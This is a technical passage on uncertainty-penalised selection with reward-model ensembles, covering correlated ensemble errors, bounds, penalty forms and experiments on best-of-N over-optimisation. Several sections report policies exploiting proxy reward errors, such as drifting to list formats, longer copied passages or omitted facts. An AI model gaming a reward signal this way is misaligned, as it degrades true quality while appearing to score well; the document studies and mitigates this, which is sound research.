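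For five members with v = 1 and N = 32, the bound is 1.2 if the errors are independent and 2.4 if ρ is 0.8. At N = 1,000, it rises to 1.7 and 3.4, respectively. The expected regret is at most twice the bound, but this limit is loose. In Afrin and Shihab's simulations with normal errors, the average regret never exceeded 12% of that limit. Heavy-tailed errors violate the assumption about errors. A search that uses earlier scores to decide which answers to try next can also violate it, unless the assumption still holds given everything observed so far in the search.

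### What tests on real reward models found

Gleave and Irving tested whether an ensemble's disagreement correlates with its error. They first trained a reward model on a full dataset of human comparisons between summaries and treated its predicted probabilities as the truth. They then trained ensembles on part of the data, with labels drawn from those probabilities. For each pair of summaries, they compared the variance of the members' predictions with the distance between the ensemble's prediction and the truth. The rank correlation was 0.25 with three members and peaked at 0.36 with 42 members. Disagreement therefore explained at most about 13% of the variation in the ranks of the errors.

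In a separate experiment, Gleave and Irving used disagreement to choose which of 16 random comparisons to label next, repeating this until they had 4,096 labels. The resulting reward model was no more accurate than one trained on randomly chosen comparisons. The ensemble's average predictions were still well calibrated: when it gave a probability of 70%, it was right about 70% of the time. Good calibration on average therefore doesn't show that σ can identify individual errors. Gleave and Irving suspect that the ensemble's members were too similar because they came from one pretrained model. They tested only summaries, and their measure of error doesn't distinguish underestimates from overestimates.

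Eisenstein and colleagues tested that suspicion the following year. They pretrained five copies of T5, a language model from Google, at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). They then fine-tuned each copy five times, which gave 25 reward models per size for each of three tasks:

- summarising Reddit posts;
- acting as a helpful assistant;
- writing news summaries that stay faithful to the article.

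On ordinary test data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. The largest models had an accuracy of 71.4% on Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when one reward model picked the best of N answers, models from the same pretrained copy rated its choice higher than models from other copies did. Given 16 answers to choose from, two models from different copies picked different ones more than half the time.

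Separate pretraining therefore exposed errors that an ensemble built from one pretrained model would have missed, and led to better choices. Each reward model or ensemble chose the best of 64 summaries of Reddit posts, and a larger reward model was used to compare the chosen summaries with unselected ones. Summaries chosen by single reward models won 85.3% of these comparisons on average, compared with 87.3% for ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning and 90% for ensembles whose members differed in pretraining. The ensembles chose by their members' average score, and subtracting one standard deviation from it made little difference.

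All the ensemble members shared some errors. Eisenstein and colleagues used the reward models to train answering models with reinforcement learning and found five changes that the ensembles didn't prevent. The share of assistant answers in list form rose from about 8% in the preference data to about 50% for the ensemble and for three of its members. A simple check of the preference data would not have predicted this, because lists were equally common among preferred and rejected answers. Reddit summaries doubled in length, and so did the passages they copied from the post. News summaries became shorter and left out more of the numbers, since a summary that states less is easier to keep accurate. They explain that ensembles tend to underestimate uncertainty far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong way.

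Newer studies still find strongly correlated errors. Afrin and Shihab tested panels drawn from five reward models in three model families, with a sixth reward model standing in for the true score. A panel of four reduced error variance only about as much as 1.5 independent models would. They also cite Kohli (2026), in which nine leading models from seven families, acting as judges, were equivalent to about two independent votes. If the same formula applies, that corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.44.

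*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares the ratings of model judges with reference labels on seven sets of graded answers. On all seven, the judges agreed more with each other than with the labels. On at least five, every pair of judges agreed more with each other than any judge did with the labels. Errors shared by the judges would produce this pattern, but noise in the labels could also contribute.

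Afrin and Shihab also ran a test on mathematics questions from GSM8K, which have exact answers. Panels of all five reward models chose a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single models did (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). With 32 candidates for each of 120 questions, selecting by the plain average gave a correct answer to 12 questions, and selecting by the average with an uncertainty penalty gave a correct answer to 13. The answering model solved only 3% of the questions, so the comparison may not carry over to stronger models.

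Estimators that measure distance from the training data have had mixed results. Zhang and colleagues trained an answering model against a 7-billion-parameter proxy reward model and took the true scores from a 13-billion-parameter gold model. Their last-layer σ rose as the gap between proxy and gold scores grew. The σ of an ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter models followed the gap less closely, particularly on Reddit summaries, and this remained true with five members. However, σ and the gap both tended to grow during training, so comparing early answers with late ones could explain much of the agreement. The agreement therefore doesn't show that σ can separate overrated from underrated answers to the same prompt.

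Xu and colleagues report correlations of only −0.21 and −0.23 between their uncertainty estimate and accuracy on two benchmarks. Even so, sending the most uncertain pairs to a slower, more accurate model raised overall accuracy more than sending the same number of random pairs. Choosing which answers to check only requires knowing where errors are more likely, but a penalty for uncertainty also relies on those errors being overestimates.

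### Testing σ on the task

A developer therefore has to test σ on the task, with labels from outside the ensemble. The labels should cover the answers that the system would select, because Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models looked almost identical on ordinary data. The developer can generate N candidates for each of a few hundred prompts not used in training, then label the candidate with the highest mean score, the one with the highest LCB, several other high scorers and a few random candidates.

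Exact checks, such as known numerical answers or unit tests for code, make the best labels, and careful human ratings are the usual alternative. A stronger reward model is a risky substitute. In Eisenstein and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments, over-optimisation looked smaller when measured with a larger reward model trained on the same preferences than when measured with an independent language model. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families as stand-ins for the true score. The two models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics questions and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

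Noise in the labels also inflates the estimated variance of the averaged error. If a label is too high by η, every member's measured error is too low by η, which looks exactly like shared error. In a simulation where the averaged error had a variance of 0.625, labels with a noise variance of 1 gave an estimate of 1.63. The remedy is to label each answer twice by independent methods, measure the error against each label and take the covariance of the two measurements. In the simulation, this gave an estimate of 0.62. It works only if the two labels' errors are unrelated to each other and to the errors of the ensemble.

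The signed error, μ(x) − t(x), is the one to compare with σ, and computing it requires the mean scores and labels to be on the same scale. The conversion should be fitted on a separate set of labelled answers. If answers are labelled right or wrong, for example, the mean score has to be converted to a probability of being right, and σ has to be in the same units.

The comparison has to be made within each prompt, because the system chooses between answers to the same prompt, and a single correlation over all prompts can be misleading. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), which used 5,000 prompts with four answers each, a model judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels overall, but only 0.27 within prompts. Choosing by those scores captured 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have made over a random choice.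 Much of the overall agreement came from differences between prompts, which don't help the system choose. The judge's coarse scale also produced ties in 67% of the comparisons between two answers.

The same thing can happen with σ, as in this invented example with two questions and three answers to each:

| Question | σ of the three answers | Overestimates of the same answers |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.10, 0.12, 0.14 | 0.12, 0.10, 0.08 |
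| Hard | 0.40, 0.42, 0.44 | 0.42, 0.40, 0.38 |

Over all six answers, the correlation between σ and the overestimate is 0.98. Within each question it is −1, so the penalty falls most heavily on the least overrated answer. Subtracting each question's average from σ and from the overestimate before calculating the correlation removes the differences between questions, which produce the high overall figure.

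A more direct check is to take the prompts on which the LCB rule and the mean-maximising rule choose different answers, and compare the labels of those answers. If the rules differ on 60 prompts and the LCB choice is better on 38 of them, the evidence for the penalty is borderline, because a split at least that uneven, in either direction, would occur by chance about 5% of the time.

The next test is coverage among the top scorers, meaning how often their true scores are at least μ − kσ. Coverage can be low here even when σ is right. If 100 equally good answers have independent normal errors and σ is correct, the true score of a randomly chosen answer is above its lower limit at k = 2 about 98% of the time. For the answer with the highest μ, this falls to about 10% because of the optimiser's curse. The drop should not occur if μ and σ come from a correct Bayesian posterior, so a clear drop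 under a Bayesian model is evidence that the model is wrong. Coverage among the random candidates shows whether σ is also too small before any selection.

Finally, the test can be repeated as N grows. Generating the largest set once, say 256 candidates per prompt, and using its first 4, 16 and 64 as the smaller sets saves labels. If the answers are equally good, their errors are independent and normal, and σ is correct, the top scorer's overestimate divided by its σ would average about 1.0, 1.8, 2.3 and 2.8 at N = 4, 16, 64 and 256. Much larger averages mean that σ is too small for the answers that tend to be selected. Plotting the length, format and amount of copying of the selected answers against N needs no labels, and could reveal the kinds of shared error that Eisenstein and colleagues found. If the true scores of the selected answers fall as N grows while their σ stays flat, the penalty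 is missing the errors responsible for the fall, and a larger multiplier is unlikely to fix that.

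## Choosing the form and size of the penalty

Even if σ passes these tests, we still need to choose how the penalty depends on σ and how large it should be. Theory suggests a multiplier, but its guarantee is vacuous when each option has only a few scores. In that case, we have to use labelled data to choose the size.

### The multiplier from theory

Suppose each of N options has m independent scores whose expected value is the option's true score t(x), and all scores lie in a range of width R. An option's scores have average μ(x) and standard deviation s(x), calculated with m − 1 in the denominator. The *empirical Bernstein bound* limits how far μ(x) is likely to exceed t(x), using the sample variance s(x)² in place of the unknown true variance.

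Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, improved the constants in this bound. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DARC*, a paper on choosing answers when raters disagree, apply it to all N options at once by giving each a failure probability of δ/N. The chance that any of the N limits fails is then at most δ, even if the options' scores depend on each other. With probability at least 1 − δ, every option satisfies

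t(x) ≥ μ(x) − s(x)√(2 ln(2N/δ)/m) − 7R ln(2N/δ)/(3(m − 1)).

With 64 options, five scores per option and a failure probability of 10%, ln(2N/δ) is ln 1,280, or about 7.15. The multiplier on s(x) is √(2 × 7.15/5) ≈ 1.7. The last term is 7 × 7.15/12 ≈ 4.2 times R, the whole range of scores.

No true score can be more than R below the average, so the bound gives no information here. The last term is the same for every option, so it doesn't affect the ranking, and the rule still picks the option with the largest μ(x) − 1.7s(x). But that value can't be claimed as a lower limit with 90% confidence. A slightly better version of the bound, which *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) credits to Gao and Zhou, has m in place of m − 1 in the last term, but this only reduces the term to 3.3R.

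The empirical Bernstein bound tightens slowly as scores are added. Its last term falls below R at 18 scores per option and below R/10 at 168, where the multiplier is 0.29. With five scores, Hoeffding's inequality gives a tighter limit, 0.80R below the average, without using the spread. The empirical Bernstein bound does better when there are many scores and they vary little. For 1,000 scores with a standard deviation of 0.1R, its margin is 0.029R, compared with 0.057R from Hoeffding. Maurer and Pontil used this advantage in a learning method that penalises the variability of losses. In some problems, the method's excess loss shrinks in proportion to 1/m, compared with 1/√m for minimising the average loss.

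An ensemble doesn't meet the bound's assumptions. Its members may share errors, so their expected score can differ from the true score. At best, the bound then applies to the average score that an unlimited number of similarly trained members would give. In practice, k is a setting to tune. Zou and colleagues use the bound to justify the form μ − kσ and choose k on held-out data.

### Spread and standard error

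The multiplier of 1.7 applies to s, the spread of the individual scores. The multiplier for the standard error of their average, s/√m, is √(2 ln(2N/δ)), or 3.8. A developer who multiplies the standard error by 1.7 subtracts only 0.76s, less than half of what the formula requires. Multiplying the spread by 3.8 subtracts more than twice the required amount.

For an ensemble, the standard error is usually too small as well, because it is calculated as if the members erred independently. If the errors of five members have a correlation of 0.4, the error of their average score is about as large as the spread of their scores, but the standard error is only about half that. The divisor in the standard deviation also matters a little, since dividing by m instead of m − 1 makes the result 11% smaller for five scores, and software packages have different defaults.

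A penalty for sampling error should shrink as human ratings accumulate. With 1,000 ratings per answer, the multiplier above would be only 0.12. A penalty on divisive answers should not shrink with more ratings. Zou and colleagues link a penalty on the standard deviation to sampling error and a penalty on the variance to aversion to disagreement, but both penalties demote answers that raters disagree about.

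### Six ways to penalise uncertainty

The rules below all favour options with a high mean and low uncertainty. Here σ is the spread across ensemble members and rⱼ is the score from member j.

| Form | Option chosen | Adjustment if all scores grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | Largest μ − kσ | None |
| Variance | Largest μ − λσ² | Divide λ by 10 |
| Minimum | Largest lowest score, min rⱼ | None |
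| Entropic value | Largest −β ln(average of exp(−rⱼ/β)) | Multiply β by 10 |
| Cap | Largest μ among options with σ ≤ c | Multiply c by 10 |
| Near-tie rule | Smallest σ among options with μ within ε of the best | Multiply ε by 10 |

**Variance.** A variance penalty grows with the square of σ, and its strength depends on the scale of the scores. Take options A and B from the earlier list, with means of 0.80 and 0.76 and standard deviations of 0.20 and 0.08. With λ = 1, A scores 0.760 and B scores 0.754, so the rule picks A. If the scale is ten times as large, A scores 8 − 4 = 4 and B scores 7.6 − 0.64 = 6.96, so the rule picks B with the same λ. This matters when a developer replaces one reward model with another whose scores cover a different range.

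The argument that limits the cost of the LCB rule works for any penalty, because it uses only the fact that the chosen option l has the highest penalised score. For a variance penalty it gives

0 ≤ μ(g) − μ(l) ≤ λ(σ²(g) − σ²(l)) = λ(σ(g) + σ(l))(σ(g) − σ(l)).

The penalty therefore acts like a multiplier of λ(σ(g) + σ(l)), which grows with the options' uncertainty. In the example on the larger scale, the bound is 3.36 and the loss is 0.4.

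A variance penalty can also select a few options that the LCB rule, μ − kσ, never does. If option E, which has a standard deviation of 0.07, had a mean of 0.745 instead of 0.72, a variance penalty with λ = 10.5 would select it from the list, but the LCB rule would still not select it at any k.

**The minimum.** Scoring each option by the lowest score from any ensemble member implicitly sets the penalty's strength through the number of members. For independent, normally distributed scores, the minimum is on average μ − 0.85σ with three members, μ − 1.16σ with five and μ − 1.54σ with ten. The result is noisy because it depends on one member. It is also sensitive to the arbitrary constants in preference-trained reward models. If one member scores every answer to a prompt 2 points lower than the others do, the minimum may always come from that member, and the ensemble then ranks the answers exactly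 as that member would alone.

**The entropic value.** This rule averages exp(−rⱼ/β) over the members, which gives low scores extra weight, and converts the result back to the scale of the scores. A smaller β makes it more cautious. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that it connects several of the other forms. As β grows, it approaches the mean, and as β shrinks towards zero, it approaches the minimum. For normally distributed uncertainty, the average of exp(−r/β) is exp(−μ/β + σ²/(2β²)), so the entropic value is exactly

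μ − σ²/(2β),

a variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β).

The two can differ a lot when the scores aren't normal. Suppose eight of ten members score an answer 1 and the other two score it 0, so μ is 0.8 and σ² is 0.16.

| β | Entropic value | μ − σ²/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.08 | −0.80 |

At β = 0.05, the variance formula puts the answer far below the lowest score any member gave it, which the entropic value can't do. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance formula for small ensembles. With five members, the estimate of σ² is very noisy, and the features of the distribution that make the two formulas differ are even harder to estimate. The entropic value of a small sample is also too high on average, because the sample often misses the lowest scores.

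Adding a constant to all scores doesn't change the entropic rule's choice, but multiplying them by one can. Zou and colleagues, who combine several reward models, therefore rescale each model's scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over the candidates for each prompt. As a side effect, the same β penalises small disagreements heavily on a prompt where the candidates score nearly alike.

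A cap of 0.07 selects option E in its original form, which the LCB rule can't do. But a cap doesn't limit how much mean score the choice gives up, since it rejects an option just above the limit however high its mean. Zou and colleagues cap the gap between the mean and the entropic value, and set the cap so that about a quarter of the candidates for each prompt qualify. Some candidates therefore always qualify, but the cap rejects most answers even when all are well measured, and accepts some even when all are poorly measured.

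The near-tie rule directly ensures that the chosen mean is at most ε below the best. From the earlier list, it selects B with ε = 0.05 and E with ε = 0.08. But it may give up the full ε for a tiny reduction in σ. Zou and colleagues apply the rule to entropic values instead of means, and this version did best in most of their comparisons.

The standard deviation is a sensible penalty to start with for most uses, because k has no units and the bound on how much mean score it gives up is easy to interpret. The cap is better when someone can say in advance how much uncertainty is acceptable, and the near-tie rule is better when they can say how much mean score they are willing to give up.

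### Worst cases over nearby distributions

*Distributionally robust optimisation* chooses the option that does best in the worst case over a set of probability distributions close to the estimated one. Depending on how it measures closeness, it produces either the standard-deviation form or the entropic form.

Let P be the estimated distribution of an option's score, for instance equal weight on each ensemble member. An imagined adversary replaces it with another distribution Q to make the average score as low as possible. Write the ratio of Q's weights to P's as 1 + h(r), where h averages zero under P. The χ² divergence between the two distributions is the average of h² under P. Suppose the adversary has to keep it at or below k². The change in the average score is

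E_Q[r] − μ = E_P[h(r)(r − μ)] ≥ −kσ.

The last step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the average of a product is at least minus the product of the two factors' root-mean-square sizes, here k and σ. The worst case is therefore no lower than μ − kσ. It equals μ − kσ when h(r) = −k(r − μ)/σ, so the adversary raises the weight of low scores and reduces the weight of high ones, with a change that is linear in the score.

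Weights can't be negative, so this works only if no score exceeds μ + σ/k. Suppose five members give scores of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, with a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.141. At k = 0.5 the adversary's weights are 0.34, 0.27, 0.20, 0.13 and 0.06, and the weighted average is μ − 0.5σ = 0.63. Above k = 0.71 the weight on the highest score would have to be negative, so the LCB is lower than any average the adversary can produce. At k = 2 the LCB is 0.42, although no member gave a score below 0.5.

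The lowest of any five scores can't be more than 2σ below their mean, so with k above 2 the LCB is below every member's score whenever the members disagree. The multiplier of 1.7 from the empirical Bernstein bound is for a standard deviation with m − 1 in the denominator, so it corresponds to k = 1.9 here. Even with that multiplier, the LCB is nearly always below the lowest member's score.

The entropic form results from using the KL divergence as a cost instead of a limit. The adversary now chooses Q to minimise E_Q[r] + βKL(Q‖P). Let Z be the average of exp(−r/β) under P, and let Q* be P reweighted in proportion to exp(−r/β). For any Q,

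E_Q[r] + βKL(Q‖P) = βKL(Q‖Q*) − β ln Z.

KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The minimum is therefore at Q = Q* and equals −β ln Z, the entropic value. In the example with eight scores of 1 and two of 0, Q* at β = 0.2 puts 97% of the weight on the two scores of 0.

These derivations explain the form of each penalty but not its size, because k and β measure how far the adversary can go, which the theory doesn't specify. Hahami and colleagues suggest a default for reinforcement learning, where training already subtracts a multiple of the KL divergence from the original model. They use that multiple as β, so there is no extra setting to choose. But they acknowledge that the two numbers serve different purposes and needn't be equal, and the paper is purely theoretical. Best-of-N has no such coefficient to reuse.

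The mathematics doesn't establish that uncertain answers should be penalized, either, because Hahami and colleagues also derive a formula with the opposite sign. They treat exp(r/β) as the probability that an answer is optimal and average it over the uncertainty in r. For normal uncertainty this gives μ + σ²/(2β), a bonus for uncertain answers. The penalty appears only if we assume that an adversary controls the uncertainty. That assumption is reasonable for a selection rule that favors overestimated answers.

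A more serious limitation is that the adversary can only reweight scores that P already allows, so neither form protects against a shared error.

### Adjusting caution to each prompt

*Best-of-Tails* varies the degree of caution between prompts, using only the scores of a single reward model. It limits how far selection moves the distribution of answers away from the original model's, rather than using a σ for each answer.

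The method interpolates between two existing rules that draw one of the N candidates at random, with weights that rise with the score r. Soft best-of-N uses weights proportional to exp(r/λ), which strongly favour the top scores. Inference-time pessimism uses weights that rise in a straight line, here 1 + r/λ. The first corresponds to a penalty on KL divergence and the second to a penalty on χ² divergence. Best-of-Tails uses the weight

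[1 + (α − 1)r/λ]^(1/(α − 1)),

which approaches the exponential rule as α approaches 1 and equals the linear rule at α = 2. With λ = 0.1, a candidate that scores 1 gets 148 times the weight of one that scores 0.5 under the exponential rule, 2.9 times at α = 1.5 and 1.8 times under the linear rule.

To set α, the method looks at how the top scores crowd together. It scales scores to lie between 0 and 1 and assumes that the share of answers within u of the maximum is about u^(1/κ). If κ is 0.5, 1% of answers score above 0.9, and if κ is 2, 32% do. The paper calls a large κ a heavy tail, although many good scores near a fixed maximum are quite different from the rare, enormous errors that the term usually refers to. The Hill estimator calculates κ from the highest √N or so scores, as the average logarithm of the ratio between the next-highest score's distance from the maximum and each top score's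 distance. The method then sets

α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀),

where κ₀ is normally the median κ over all the prompts. A typical prompt gets α = 1.5, and prompts with more crowded top scores get more caution.

The theoretical argument compares the rules by their upper bounds on regret. Each bound subtracts the gain in proxy score and adds a distortion term, which is the reward model's average error multiplied by a measure of how unevenly the rule weights the answers. When κ is small, high scores are rare, and the exponential rule gains more from them. When κ is large, the paper concludes that the distortion matters more, which favours the linear rule.

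That second conclusion depends on how accurate the reward model is. Under the paper's approximate formulas for large κ, and with enough samples to ignore sampling error, the exponential rule with λ = 0.1 has the smaller bound if the reward model's root-mean-square error is below about 0.018 on the 0–1 scale. With λ = 1, the threshold is about 0.63. The method doesn't estimate this error, so it may be cautious even on prompts where the reward model is reliable.

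The experiments covered grade-school and competition mathematics and college-level multiple-choice questions. They used three answering models of 2 to 7 billion parameters and four reward models, with N up to 1,024. As N grew, best-of-N and soft best-of-N typically raised the share of correct answers and then lowered it. The linear rule avoided the fall but stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails generally reached a higher peak than the linear rule without the later decline of best-of-N. But in one combination of models on multiple-choice questions it only matched best-of-N, and in one on grade-school mathematics it ended up close to the linear rule. The pattern was similar on open-ended prompts, with another reward model as the judge.

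The estimate of κ is unreliable with fewer than about 50 candidates, and λ and κ₀ still need tuning. Gui and colleagues found that the spread of top scores didn't predict where limiting N would help, which is another reason to test the method on labelled answers first. The method doesn't distinguish between two answers with the same score, so it can't replace a σ that does.

### Tuning k and N together

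The best penalty depends on how many candidates the system chooses from, so a developer should vary both. For example, suppose the standard deviations for Wahi's five outputs, a to e, are 0.02, 0.04, 0.15, 0.35 and 0.60, so rarer outputs are more uncertain. The table gives the exact average true reward of the chosen output.

| k | N = 1 | N = 4 | N = 16 | N = 64 | N = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
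| 0 | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With k = 0.5, the penalty is too weak because it demotes the worst overrated output, e, but not d, so the true reward still falls at large N. With k = 4, it is so strong that the rule ranks the ordinary output b above the better but less certain c, and extra candidates bring no improvement after N = 4. The true reward keeps improving as N grows only with k = 1. A test at N = 4 would hardly separate the first three settings, although their results at N = 256 range from 0.18 to 0.90. Zou and colleagues tune their settings with a fixed number of candidates, which is enough only if the deployed system uses the same number.

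On a real task, the developer can follow the same plan with trusted labels:

1. Generate candidates for unused prompts in the same way as for the test of σ, and record μ and σ for each candidate.
2. For each combination of k (such as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4) and N (such as 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256), find the answer that the rule would choose for each prompt.
3. Label every answer that at least one combination chooses. Many combinations choose the same answer, which keeps the number of labels down. If checking is automatic, label all the candidates and average over many random subsets of each size, as in the Best-of-Tails experiments.
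4. For each k, plot the average true score of the chosen answers against N, with their average mean score and σ alongside.

If the penalty is too weak, the curve rises and then falls, while the mean score of the chosen answers keeps rising. If the penalty is too strong, the curve levels off early at a modest score. Reading the chosen answers helps to confirm that a penalty is too strong, because they tend to be safe and dull, such as short, generic replies that every reward model scores as acceptable. If raising k moves the fall to larger N or removes it, σ is detecting the relevant errors. If the curve falls at every k, the remedy is fewer candidates or a better σ.

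The theoretical multiplier grows only as √(ln N). With five scores per option and a failure probability of 10%, it rises from 1.7 at N = 64 to 2.1 at N = 4,096. A well-chosen k may need only a small increase for a longer list, but heavy-tailed errors can require a much larger one. The developer should therefore test k at the largest N the system will use.

The optimiser's curse also applies to tuning, since the best of 30 combinations on a few hundred prompts is partly lucky. With right-or-wrong labels on 300 prompts, an average score has a standard error of up to 2.9 percentage points. Comparing two settings only on the prompts where they differ, as in the test of σ, removes some of that noise. If several settings are close, the one with the smallest N needs the least compute. A fresh set of labelled prompts gives a fair estimate of the chosen setting's performance.

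## Selecting one answer from many candidates: the experiments

A penalized ensemble averages the scores of several reward models and subtracts a penalty for their spread. Averaging alone reduces the errors that the models don't share, so a gain over a single reward model doesn't by itself show that the penalty helps. Testing the penalty separately requires a comparison with the plain ensemble average, using the same candidates and the same N.

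### Ensembles trained on clean and noisy labels

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) is an early study that allows this comparison. Coste and colleagues followed the design of Gao and colleagues and took the true scores from a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences. A 1.4-billion-parameter model wrote up to 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 instructions. Each ensemble had five reward models, which had 44 million parameters each in the main experiment. All five started from the same pretrained model and were trained on the same comparisons. They differed only in the random starting values of the final layer and the order of the data, so σ measured sensitivity to those two choices. In a second version, Coste and colleagues made 25% of the labels wrong to imitate disagreement between human labellers.

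They ranked answers in three ways: by the members' average score, by their lowest score, and by the average minus half the variance. Suppose four members give an answer the same score and the fifth scores it δ higher. The average rises by 0.2δ and the lowest score doesn't change. The variance is 0.16δ², so the average minus half the variance changes by 0.2δ − 0.08δ², which is negative once δ exceeds 2.5. The standard deviation is 0.4δ, so the LCB rule would change the score by (0.2 − 0.4k)δ, which is negative for every positive δ if k is above 0.5.

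Coste and colleagues found that with clean labels, all three rules, including the plain average, improved the final true score by up to about 30% over the average single reward model. With noisy labels, the improvement was up to about 75% (the paper's abstract gives 70%), but the rules differed at large N, where the true score of the chosen answers fell under the plain average but not under the two cautious rules.

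They also counted how often each rule's final choice beat a single reward model's choice, so a rule that chose equally well would win 50% of the time. The table gives the results with noisy labels and N = 12,500.

| Size of each reward model | Plain average | Average minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|
| 7 million parameters | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| 44 million | 57.8% | 58.2% |
| 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 73.8% |

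Selecting by the lowest score won 58.3% of the time at 44 million parameters, about the same as the variance penalty. The standard deviations reported with these figures, 0.8 to 1.4 points, describe how the win rate varied with the single model used as the opponent. They don't give the uncertainty of the difference between two rules.

Coste and colleagues chose a variance multiplier of 0.5 because it performed best, although most reasonable values worked well. Ensembles of four reward models did noticeably better than ensembles of three, and a fifth model added little. The single reward model with the highest validation loss did not lead to over-optimisation, while some with lower losses did, which is a reason to be cautious about choosing reward models by their accuracy on held-out comparisons.

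There are two reasons for caution about the noisy-label result. All five ensemble members trained on the same wrong labels, so they could share the errors those labels caused, and the spread of their scores wouldn't reflect those errors. Random mislabelling also doesn't reproduce the way human labellers disagree more on some answers than on others.

Generating and scoring the answers took about 700 hours on A100 graphics processors, so the study reused one large set of answers for every smaller n. If the answers to a prompt are ranked from lowest to highest proxy score, the answer at rank i has the highest proxy score in C(i − 1, n − 1) of the C(N, n) possible subsets of size n. With five answers and n = 2, the answers at ranks 2 to 5 get weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and the weighted average of their true scores is the exact average over all subsets. Anyone tuning k and N can use this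 formula instead of random subsets, after ranking the answers by penalised score. The resulting curves are smooth, but the smoothness can mislead because neighbouring points share most of their data, and there is only one subset per prompt when n equals the number of stored answers.

### Penalties from a Laplace approximation

Yang and colleagues ran the same kind of test a year later, again with 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. Their proxy had 70 million parameters, and they obtained σ from the Laplace approximation over its adapter weights.

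Without a penalty, the true score of the chosen answers rose as N grew, then fell at large N. Subtracting a multiple of either the standard deviation or the variance gave considerably better results. The two penalties performed similarly, though the variance may have done slightly better at smaller N.

Averaging several reward models without any penalty also did much better than using a single model. Yang and colleagues then added the Laplace penalty to the ensemble, and the true score improved further. This supports the penalty more directly than the comparison with a single model does, but they report it only in plots and words, so the size of the extra gain is hard to state. They also show curves for a range of k, and picking the best curve means tuning k on the test prompts.

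Their ensemble penalty does not use the disagreement between members. If member j has a Laplace standard deviation of σⱼ and there are J members, the penalty uses

σ = √(σ₁² + … + σ_J²) / J.

For five members, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, the formula gives a standard error of 0.22. It assumes that the members' errors are independent. If they share errors, the correct value would be closer to 0.5. A larger k can make up for this if the errors are equally correlated for every answer, but not if they are more correlated for the answers the rule tends to select.

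The two studies are not independent evidence. They share a gold model, a family of small language models and an author.

### Why best-of-N gets worse as N grows

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, explain the decline without assuming anything about the shape of the errors. Let p(y) be the probability that the answering model writes answer y to a given prompt, and let ε² be the average squared error of the reward model over answers drawn from that model. A small ε² means that the reward model is accurate on common answers, but its error on a rare answer y can still be as large as ε/√p(y) without pushing the average above ε².

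Best-of-N can return an answer y only if y is among the N samples, which has probability at most N·p(y). The average squared error of the returned answer is therefore at most Nε², and its average absolute error is at most ε√N. With ε = 0.05, the limit on the average absolute error is 0.2 at N = 16 and 0.8 at N = 256.

A larger N also makes it more likely that a good answer is among the candidates. To measure how hard good answers are to find, Huang and colleagues compare best-of-N with a target distribution q that favours good answers. The *coverage coefficient* C(q) is the average of q(y)/p(y) over answers drawn from q. If the target always gives one particular answer that the model writes 5% of the time, C is 20. For scores between 0 and 1, the regret relative to the target is then at most a constant times

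C ln(1/ε²)/N + ε√N.

The first term falls with N and the second rises. At the best N, the bound is roughly C^(1/3)ε^(2/3), apart from logarithms. Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-N can do this badly. In some problems its regret grows in proportion to ε√N, and for every N there is a problem in which its regret is at least about ε^(2/3). No method that has only the proxy scores and the model's probabilities can guarantee regret below about ε√C. With ε = 0.01 and a small C, these two limits are roughly 0.05 and 0.01.

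Best-of-N falls short because N must be large enough to find good answers but small enough to keep out rare answers with inflated scores.

### Pessimism without a σ for each answer

Huang and colleagues separate the two jobs with a second parameter, β. Their method, InferenceTimePessimism, is the source of the linear weights that Best-of-Tails uses as its most cautious setting. It doesn't estimate the uncertainty of any answer. Instead, it limits how far selection can raise the probability of rare answers, by choosing the distribution π that maximises

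average proxy score under π − β(C(π) − 1)/2.

C(π) is 1 if π is the original model and grows as π concentrates on answers that the model rarely writes. The solution gives each answer the probability p(y)·max(0, r(y) − λ)/β, where r is the proxy score and λ is a threshold that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The method approximates this distribution as follows:

1. Draw N candidates and score them.
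2. Find the λ at which the average of max(0, r − λ) over the candidates equals β.
3. Go through a set of N candidates in order, accepting each with probability (r − λ)/(R − λ), where R is the highest possible score. Candidates below the threshold have no chance.
4. Return the first accepted candidate, or an extra unselected answer if none is accepted.

For Wahi's five outputs, the proxy's average squared error is 0.016, so ε is 0.126. If β is 0.05 and the number of candidates is unlimited, the threshold is 0.576, which rules out the two common, mediocre outputs, a and b. The method accepts c, the best output, 53% of the time it is drawn, d 81% of the time and e always. Because c is much more common than d and e, the method returns c in 72% of cases, d in 24% and e in 4%. The average true reward is 0.75, while best-of-N peaks at 0.68 at N = 8 and falls to about 0.10 at N = 1,024. The method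 needs only about 8.5 draws on average, and a larger N doesn't change how often it returns each output, because the acceptance rule stays the same.

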